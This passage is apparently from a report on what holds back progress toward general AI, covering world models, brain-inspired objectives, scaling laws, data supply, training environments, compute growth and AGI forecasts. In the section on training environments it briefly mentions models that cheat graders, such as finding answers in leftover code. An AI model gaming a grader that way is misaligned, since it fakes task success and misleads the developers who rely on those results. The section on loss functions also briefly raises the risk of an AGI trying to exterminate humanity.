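LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is for machines to learn mainly from video. A system can't predict every pixel, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His systems instead turn each scene into a summary and predict the next summary, which can omit such details. In 2025 Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to plan in laboratories that were not in those recordings, and picked up and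 placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

Sixty-two hours is very little robot practice, so video seems to teach something useful about physical objects. This doesn't show that language models lack any model of the world. They could learn a good deal about the world from text, as Agüera y Arcas argues, and they have to predict the results of their moves to do well at ARC-AGI-3. LeCun's argument is stronger for physical tasks, such as work in kitchens and workshops, than for mathematics.

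Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that any single method will be enough. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he argued that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. He wants hybrid systems with specialised components, and his favourite example is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of molecules. He also said that general intelligence may be the wrong goal for now.

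Marcus supported this with models' mistakes, such as drawing five hands when asked for three, and with the disappointing launch of GPT-5. Those examples are from 2025 and no longer show that progress has stalled, because newer general-purpose models have improved greatly since. His argument for separate parts is harder to test. Current systems already combine a language model with search, code and memory software, and these additions made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. Marcus could count that as support, but OpenAI could reply that one model did nearly all the reasoning.

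### Built-in drives as objectives

LeCun's 2022 design includes a fixed component that measures discomfort, as hunger and pain do in animals, and the system plans its actions to keep that measure low. The idea that such drives are the key to how the brain learns is older. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain trains itself on many objectives, or cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as a child grows.

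A brain area that recognises faces might begin with a crude built-in rule that two dots above a line make a face. Once it can find faces, signals from areas that deal with social rewards could train it to tell expressions apart. The second step depends on the first. Marblestone and colleagues saw no reason why a general method for finding patterns, however powerful, would learn exactly what people need to know in the order they need it.

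One of three hypotheses in 2016 concerned the brain's learning objectives. The other two were that the brain can adjust many layers of cells to reduce an error, and that it has specialised structures for particular problems. Marblestone has since put more weight on the objectives, writing in an essay for Asterisk that AI has largely mastered network designs and learning rules but has barely explored training signals.

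The small size of the genome gives him some support. It has about three billion letters, which Patel counts as 3 gigabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the brain has far more connections than that. The genome therefore cannot contain a trained network, but it could contain a learning rule and a few thousand short instructions about what to seek and avoid. It could equally contain an excellent learning rule and only a handful of these instructions, so its size does not show whether the rule or the instructions matter more.

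Drives face a problem of their own, because evolution could not know which concepts a person would learn. People feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a famous scientist, though no gene refers to scientists. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a solution. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed steering part in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Marblestone explains how they could work together with the example of a spider:

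1. A fixed circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them.
2. A predictor in the learning part tries to work out, from everything else the brain is representing, when a flinch is about to happen.
3. The person's learned concept of a spider is often active just before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on it.
4. Later, hearing that there is a spider on one's back is enough to set off the predictor, and the steering part reacts.

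Only the flinch and the predictor had to evolve. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, for reactions such as laughing, crying and tasting salt.

Asterisk gives several pieces of evidence. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates the steering part. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send separate signals to different parts of a learning centre. Young songbirds remember an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine cells respond when a note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The brain suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate.

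The songbird is the most persuasive case, because its reward changes with the situation and depends on something the bird has learned. The count of cell types is weaker evidence, because those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which would need specialised wiring even if the regions did nothing to train the cortex. Marblestone himself says that neuroscientists do not yet know how the cells connect or what most of the circuits do. He thinks testing Byrnes's theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

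If Marblestone is right, evolution's main contribution was a set of objectives, and nobody knows what most of them are. That would support the claim that researchers do not know what to train a general intelligence to do, though the answer would be a long, changing list of objectives rather than one formula, perhaps with a rule like Gershman's for choosing new ones. However, next-word prediction, which is about as simple as an objective can be, produced broad abilities without such a list. Marblestone's case is therefore better as an explanation of why people learn from so little data than as a reason why AI cannot become general. The 2024 BabyLM result modestly supports that explanation, since the winners learned more from the same text with a richer objective, although their objective was far simpler than anything he has in mind.

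### Byrnes and Richards on generality and loss functions

Byrnes set out his view of AGI most directly in a disagreement with Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University who was another author of the 2023 paper. They agree that the cortex learns by adjusting itself to reduce one or more quantities, called loss functions, but disagree about what a general system would be and which part of the problem researchers are neglecting.

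In an interview quoted in Michaël Trazzi's *Blake Richards on Why He Is Skeptical of Existential Risk*, Richards told Trazzi that no system could be good at everything. He began with the no free lunch theorem, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible task. Suppose a learner has seen three objects labelled "true" or "false" and has to guess the label of a fourth. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the fourth is equally likely to be true or false, whatever the first three were, so every method of guessing is right half the time.

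Real tasks are not like this, because the world has patterns, and Richards accepts that the theorem does not settle the question for tasks people care about. But he thinks a designer still has to choose what a system will be good at. He thought machines might become as general as people, or somewhat more so, but he did not expect one system to fold proteins, manage traffic, invent materials and chat about a visit to someone's grandmother.

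Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* argues that a general system would not need these skills beforehand. If asked to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold, or, if AlphaFold did not exist, read the literature and try to build it. Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann a laboratory, money and 30 years for each of Richards's tasks. Working out what kind of system could fold proteins and then building it may call on much the same abilities as doing so for directing traffic, even though the two tasks have little in common.

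Events since the exchange have partly supported both of them. One general-purpose model can now write software, solve hard mathematics problems and hold a conversation. That is more breadth than Richards seemed to expect, since he doubted that an AI good at programming would be good at other things. But Hu and colleagues found that training a model in one field sometimes made it worse in others, as he would have predicted, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell well short of Byrnes's von Neumann. Byrnes also underestimated language models, which he expected to be about as useful to people as Zoom or GitHub. In the updated series he announced in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he still denies that they are AGI, citing their weakness at planning and carrying out long projects on their own.

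Writing about loss functions, Byrnes argues that if researchers like Richards found the brain's learning rules, almost nothing would stop them from building AGI. He thinks they need only find these rules and the brain's general layout, which is much easier than understanding everything a particular brain has learned. An engineer can likewise train an image-recognition network without knowing what each part of the finished network does.

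Developers who understood how the brain learns would still have to choose an AGI's goals, since the same learning program can pursue opposite aims depending on its reward. Byrnes says that developers have no scientific theory for choosing loss functions that would make an AGI try to do a given thing, or even ones that would reliably keep it from trying to exterminate humanity. One reader answered that a system's architecture matters more than its loss function, and that perhaps no loss function would be safe under enough pressure. Byrnes accepted that there might be no safe loss function, but thought that the architecture he had in mind already included several loss functions.

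Byrnes and Marblestone draw different conclusions from the same picture of the brain. Marblestone thinks the right objectives may be what lets a brain learn so much from so little. Byrnes thinks the learning rules limit what a system can do, while the objectives determine whether it is safe. Unlike Garfinkel, Byrnes thinks people could build a powerful brain-like system without first learning how to give it good goals. He would like neuroscientists to find out which loss functions produce human friendship, envy and a sense of justice, so that developers could at least start from those. He is not entirely reassured by this idea, given how some humans behave.

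## The view that data or computing power sets the limit

Developers have so far made up for their models' slow learning with more text and computing power. One rival account is that they are running short of data, and another is that known methods would be enough with more computing power. Both accounts use the same formula, which estimates how much each shortage worsens a model's performance.

### A formula for two shortages

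At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a scaling law to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the model's average penalty per token after pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
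- E is the penalty that even a perfect predictor would pay, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.
- A / N^α is the extra penalty that comes from the model's limited size.
- B / D^β is the extra penalty that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

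L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

By this calculation, the shortage of data adds about twice as much to the penalty as the shortage of parameters. A penalty of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, compared with 18% for a perfect predictor.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so computing power enters the formula through both N and D. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the two needed about the same computing power. The formula predicts a penalty of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also did better on real tests, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. DeepMind trained Gopher on too little data only because it had used too much of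 its computing power on the model's size.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and the formula fitted them badly. The program that chose the constants had stopped too early, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. The old constants also implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla.

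| For a model of Chinchilla's size | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra penalty from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra penalty from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Saving from doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Saving from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

With the corrected constants, the two shortages add almost the same amount to the loss. Neither input is a strict bottleneck, because more of either always lowers the loss a little. But even unlimited text would leave the 0.081 that comes from the model's size. In economists' terms, parameters and data are complements. If both exponents are about 0.35, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 / 1.35, or about 0.74.

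Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new one that usually extrapolates better. In one test, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the older formula's, though in another the two errors were nearly equal.

These formulas don't show whether next-word prediction is the right objective. L measures only how well a model predicts the next word, so a model that reached the minimum would be a perfect predictor of human text, which may or may not be able to run a charity. A laboratory might find an equally smooth curve for a model trained only to predict weather records. It could use the curve to decide how much data and computing power to buy, but could not learn from it that the finished model would do nothing except forecast the weather.

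### How much text is left

Llama 3 was trained only two years after Chinchilla, on more than ten times as much text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when developers would use up the text people have put on the public web. They later revised the forecast with figures for 2024.

They began with the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

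Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on only 10% to 40% of web text without making their models much worse. But they count training on the same text several times as equivalent to having up to five times as much. After both adjustments, the stock of text is about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4 times a year. If that continued for 4.2 years, they would reach

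10 trillion × 2.4^4.2 = about 400 trillion

The central forecast is therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train on extra text so that they can use a smaller, cheaper model, and this could bring the date forward by a year or so.

Demand for data is growing so fast that doubling the stock would delay the limit by less than ten months. Social media and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, most of them private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the limit by about a year and a half, but doing so would seriously violate people's privacy. The researchers also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

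AI has kept improving in 2026, which is already within the forecast range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This counts against the view that a shortage of text is holding AI back now. But Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get round the limit with other sources of data and with methods that learn more from each example, so they did not predict that progress would stop when the text ran out. The data account therefore depends on how good those substitutes are.

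### Text that models write themselves

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But when researchers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models, the text they produce can become more uniform and less like human writing. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

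Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can discard mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues were less sure that the approach would work where answers are harder to verify.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the check. A model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 200 right.

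| How the laboratory filters the answers | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of the new data that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| A judge that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 180 | 160 | 47% |
| A perfect checker | 200 | 0 | 0% |

The judge in the middle row seems fairly good, but nearly half of the answers it keeps are wrong, because wrong answers far outnumbered right ones before it judged them. That share rises as the questions get harder. In work like this, a laboratory that complains of too little data is actually short of reliable checks, so the data account becomes a claim that checking sets the limit.

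### Experience as a source of data

David Silver and Richard Sutton were two of the four researchers who argued that reward is enough. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that models were close to exhausting what they could learn from people in mathematics, coding and science. The best human data had either been used in training already or soon would be, and by definition it does not contain new discoveries.

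"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes that AI agents learn mainly from their own actions and the results. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. This source of data does not run out, because as the system improves, it can attempt harder problems and learn from those too.

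AlphaProof gets its reward from a proof checker. For everyday goals, Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and steps, and one that teaches Spanish could learn from exam results. Because any single measurement can mislead, they suggest having a neural network choose and combine the measurements, and using the user's feedback to correct the network when it goes wrong.

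Learning from measurements such as heart rate would widen the range of work that a system can learn from, since nobody needs to write an answer key for them. But each measurement is still a proxy. A fitness agent might raise the step count of someone who ought to be resting, and the user might not know enough to object. The delay before feedback also varies widely, since a proof checker responds almost immediately while a Spanish exam may be months away. Silver and Sutton could reply that temporal-difference learning lets a long-lived agent learn from early signs of later results.

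Villalobos and colleagues similarly think that models will probably have to learn from the real world to know more about it than people do.

### The market for practice tasks

Developers already buy a simpler form of experience. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use training environments. An environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as an imitation of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it combines an instruction with a grader. The instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader would then compare with a correct copy. An environment like this can hold hundreds of tasks.

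| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| The computing power to train a model on one task | about $2,400 |

A developer who wants to be the only buyer pays four or five times as much. The last row, an estimate by the company Mechanize, helps explain why developers care so much about quality. If a $200 task has a faulty grader, they may also waste the $2,400 of computing power they spend on it.

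Figures for total spending are much less certain. According to Barber and Denain, the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investor Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected that amount to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be only $450 million. Anthropic may never have spent the larger sum, since the report described only a plan under discussion.

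The sellers' revenue gives a rough upper range. The Information later saw a financial document from Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and assess models. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the document showed revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. By June, Mercor's annual revenue rate was $2 billion. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives annual rates of more than $1 billion for its competitor Handshake and $500 million for another, Micro1. The three companies' rates total about $3.5 billion a year, though the companies pass much of the money on to their contractors.

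Most of this revenue may have little to do with environments, because the same companies also sell expert ratings and written answers. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports a purchase that suggests Mercor expects environments to matter more. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but notes that nobody gives a separate figure for environments.

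Computing power costs far more than data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The combined revenue of the data suppliers Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 is less than a tenth of that.

Low spending on tasks does not prove that good tasks are plentiful. Developers with that much money would presumably buy more of them if they could. The people Barber and Denain interviewed could find experts without much trouble, but they struggled to keep the tasks reliable as the number of contractors grew, since some contractors let a language model do the work and some graders reward cheating. In a programming task, for example, a model may find the answer in a later version of the code that the builder forgot to remove. One founder said that only the difficulty of producing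 good enough tasks limited the company's revenue.

Barber and Denain conclude that creating tasks and environments has become a key bottleneck, and that without good ones, developers risk wasting much of the computing power they put into reinforcement learning. This supports a milder version of the checking claim, that reliable checks are scarce and limit what the other inputs can achieve. But developers are getting more of them. Micro1's revenue grew fivefold in eight months, and the tasks now cover expense reports, customer records and slides as well as mathematics and code.

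### Missing data that a checker cannot supply

Robotics has a shortage of data that better checks would not fix. It is often easy to check with a camera whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but developers lack records of how to move. People have written trillions of words for their own reasons, but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers while washing dishes.

Practice can fill the gap only slowly. Each of the main experiments by Yin and colleagues used 61,440 answers, which computers produced and scored in hours. A robot that took one minute per attempt would need 1,024 hours, or about 43 days without a pause, for the same number of attempts, and someone would have to reset the objects between them. A laboratory can use many robots at once or practise in simulation, but the simulation has to imitate friction, cloth and liquids well enough for the skill to work in a real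 kitchen.

Companies have started to collect the missing records. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 has hundreds of people recording how they handle everyday objects at home, as training material for robots. The recordings give robots examples to imitate, much as writers' text did for language models, and nobody has to grade them.

Private knowledge is another example. If a model lacks information about why a company abandoned a product in 2019, a grader that marks its guesses wrong will not help much. The model needs the company's files or an account from someone who was there. METR's outside contractors also lacked inside knowledge of its software, although their tasks were clear.

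The data account is therefore most independent of the checking claim where models lack information about the world. It adds least to that claim in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where models can generate their own attempts and the supply of useful data depends on sorting the good attempts from the bad.

### How computing power has grown

According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold overall. Developers have used more chips, run them for longer and bought better ones. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar spent on chips buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two rates give roughly the fivefold annual growth in computing power.

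By the corrected scaling law, five times the computing power removes about a quarter of the remaining avoidable penalty, if the developer divides that power well between model size and training data. Another fivefold increase removes about a quarter of what is left. The penalty keeps falling, but each further reduction of the same absolute size takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

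The largest training runs now use far more computing power than Chinchilla's, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The first model Epoch put above 10²⁶ was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Its successor Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, some 25 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run in a summary from September 2026.

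There appears to be no public estimate of the computing power used to train the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) comes closest. It estimates how much computing power each of the largest developers uses, but those totals combine research, training and serving customers, so the amount used for any one model cannot be worked out from them. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the big gains of 2026 came from much larger training runs.

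### A better model from less computing power

GPT-5 is the hardest case to explain if computing power sets the limit. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power.

The likely reason is that OpenAI changed how it divided its efforts between pretraining and later training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining as on later training. They then found ways to make later training far more productive, especially reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model might once have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million could give equal performance, for about a ninth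 of the total cost.

Data does not seem to be the only limit on a model's ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that its competitors had.

Those who stress computing power can reasonably reply that the final training run is only part of what a model costs, because developers must also run many experiments to find the methods that make that run cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more computing power in total than GPT-4.5 did. Most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to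 experiments, according to another Epoch AI analysis. A laboratory with less computing power might never have found the new methods.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, argues that GPT-4.5 was not a failure of scaling either. The post uses the eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much test scores should rise with computing power. It finds that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected, or slightly better, given a tenfold increase in computing power over GPT-4. More pretraining still worked, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve models.

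Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last. One estimate was that developers could increase computing power for the later stage tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon use as much as pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more computing power to train than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good text or training environments. The prediction remains untested because there is no estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra.

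More computing power also has not closed the gap between how models perform on tests and how they perform in ordinary jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index, on its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. This fits the view that a few more years of growth would be enough, but it would also be expected if the models had been trained on the wrong tasks.

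### Chips, power and time

Growth of five times a year will be hard to sustain. Part of it has come from training runs becoming about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year.

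The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer can grow faster than the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together were probably using less than half. But a company that starts with an eighth of the world's supply and doubles its share each year would need all of it after three years.

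Computing power also depends on electricity and construction. The largest AI data centres need close to a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and take roughly two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta plans a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, so money has not yet run short.

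These limits would slow growth but not end it. Like a shortage of text, they would also make better methods more valuable, because a developer who cannot buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has.

### Dividing past progress between computing power and methods

To judge whether better methods or more computing power has mattered more, researchers estimate how much less computing power a given result takes each year. If methods improve threefold in a year, a result that needs 300 units of computing power this year will need 100 next year. A developer who also buys five times as much computing power can then do what would have taken 15 times as much with the old methods.

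Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of roughly three a year. Villalobos and colleagues, who use that estimate, give a central figure of 2.5 and a range from 1.3 to 6.3. A later estimate is a factor of about six a year, with an interval from 1 to 50. The table shows what each rate would mean if computing power grew fivefold a year. It compares logarithms because the two rates multiply.

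| Yearly improvement in methods | Combined yearly growth | Share due to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 59% |
| 6 | 30 | 47% |
| 50 | 250 | 29% |

Computing power contributed somewhat more than methods did if the rate is 3, and slightly less if it is 6, but the interval runs from 1 to 50, which is consistent with almost any split between the two.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different results. The 2024 estimate measures how well models predict text. The later one uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a single scale of capability and identifies models that match an earlier model's capability using less computing power. Capability scores can reflect gains that text prediction does not, including those from reinforcement learning. By the 2024 measure, GPT-5 would be a great advance only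 if it were better at predicting web text, which was not the aim of its later training. The interval is wide because few pairs of models with known computing power are close enough in capability to compare.

A more basic difficulty is that a method can help more at one scale than at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes may account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as computing power grows. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

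The corrected scaling law, which changed the balance between model size and training data, saved more computing power for larger models. Before Chinchilla, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. For a model with 15 billion parameters, that was already close to the best choice, so the new rule would have saved almost nothing. But to match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, a developer would have needed a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times as much computing power. Anyone who measures progress only in the largest models will therefore credit methods with gains that depended on growing computing power.

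"Methods" is also a broad category. It includes anything that gets better results from the same computing power, such as cleaner text, better-chosen tasks and graders that are harder to fool. When OpenAI got more from GPT-5 by training it on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, the gain counted as an improvement in method, though much of it may have come from a clearer measure of success. None of these estimates separates clearer measures of success from other improvements in method, so a large share for methods could support the brain account or the checking claim equally well.

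## What each account implies for forecasts

Few people who see unclear goals, the brain, data or computing power as the obstacle to artificial general intelligence have made dated predictions, but each account implies that some kinds of progress will come sooner than others over the next few years.

| What holds AI back | What should happen if this is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
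| The field has no agreed target | Models improve fastest at whatever somebody has defined and measured, as with the ARC-AGI games | Models improve just as fast at abilities that nobody was measuring |
| Nobody knows the right training objective | Scores rise, but the same gaps remain, such as long-term memory | More training on present objectives closes those gaps |
| Success is hard to check | Results in mathematics and code keep pulling away from results in open-ended work | Open-ended work catches up although nobody has built better judges for it |
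| People cannot convey what they want | Developers keep building models that they then delay or restrict | Much more capable models go into wide use with no improvement in how well they follow instructions |
| Nobody understands how the brain learns | Models still need far more examples than people and do worst where examples are scarce | A model learns a new job from as little practice as a person, without any new idea from neuroscience |
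| Data is running out | Progress slows in fields with no new records and speeds up where companies collect some | Progress stays steady in fields where the supply of data has stopped growing |
| Computing power is too scarce | All kinds of work improve together as computing power grows, and slow down together when its growth slows | Progress continues at the same rate after growth in computing power slows |

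A growing gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in open-ended work would fit both the checking claim and the data account. Robots could help show which is right. If they improve quickly by imitating the household work that companies are now recording, then the obstacle was a lack of data.

The computing power account may be tested around 2027, when Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer. Existing forecasts were made without such results, so most of them assume that one input determines how fast AI advances.

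### Cotra's forecast from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted the best-known forecast based on computing power. She estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, which she used as a low estimate of the computation training might take. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, covered all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network roughly the size of the brain might need. She then worked out when a developer could pay for each amount, given cheaper chips, better methods and larger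 budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of about 13 years for a different milestone, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

Small changes in the assumed growth rates greatly change such forecasts. Suppose transformative AI needs a million times more computing power than developers have now. If chips, budgets and methods together deliver a 2.5-fold gain each year, reaching that level takes 15 years. If computing power grows fivefold each year, as Epoch AI reports, and better methods add a threefold yearly gain, it takes 5 years. Cotra assumed much slower progress in methods, with the computing power needed for a given result halving every two to three years.

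The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much computation as Cotra estimated for a human lifetime, yet Grok 4 could not do everything an adult can. One would expect this if the brain learns more efficiently than present methods do. Cotra had given the lifetime estimate little weight for a similar reason.

Her method also partly accounted for the difficulty of checking. She asked how much experience a system must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better. For predicting text, it is about a second's worth. If it were a day's worth, training would take 86,400 times as much computing power, which would mean a delay of about seven years if computing power grew fivefold a year. This approach assumes that more chips can make up for slow feedback. They can for a job that developers can simulate at high speed, but they can't help the literacy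 charity's trustees find out any sooner who will be able to read in three years' time.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

Many recent forecasts instead extrapolate METR's time horizons, which requires only a starting point and a doubling time. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, it would take 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours and 7 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

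| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's series since 2019 | early 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 4 months | Later readings in 2026 | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 89 days | METR's models since 2024, as of January 2026 | early 2027 | late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain because METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. All the dates in the table therefore depend on figures that the test can't reliably measure. The same problem is one reason METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are so uncertain.

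The dates also apply only if succeeding half the time is enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but 27 minutes at 80%. The difference is 3.4 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, an employer who wanted 80% reliability would have to wait about 14 months longer.

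Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) objected to people who took METR's first trend line as proof that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study had little to do with AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the argument against those forecasts. But the study still has little to do with AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and a program can score them all. If checking is the bottleneck, the trend could continue as drawn while the charity's trustees saw little benefit.

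### From test tasks to a programmer's job

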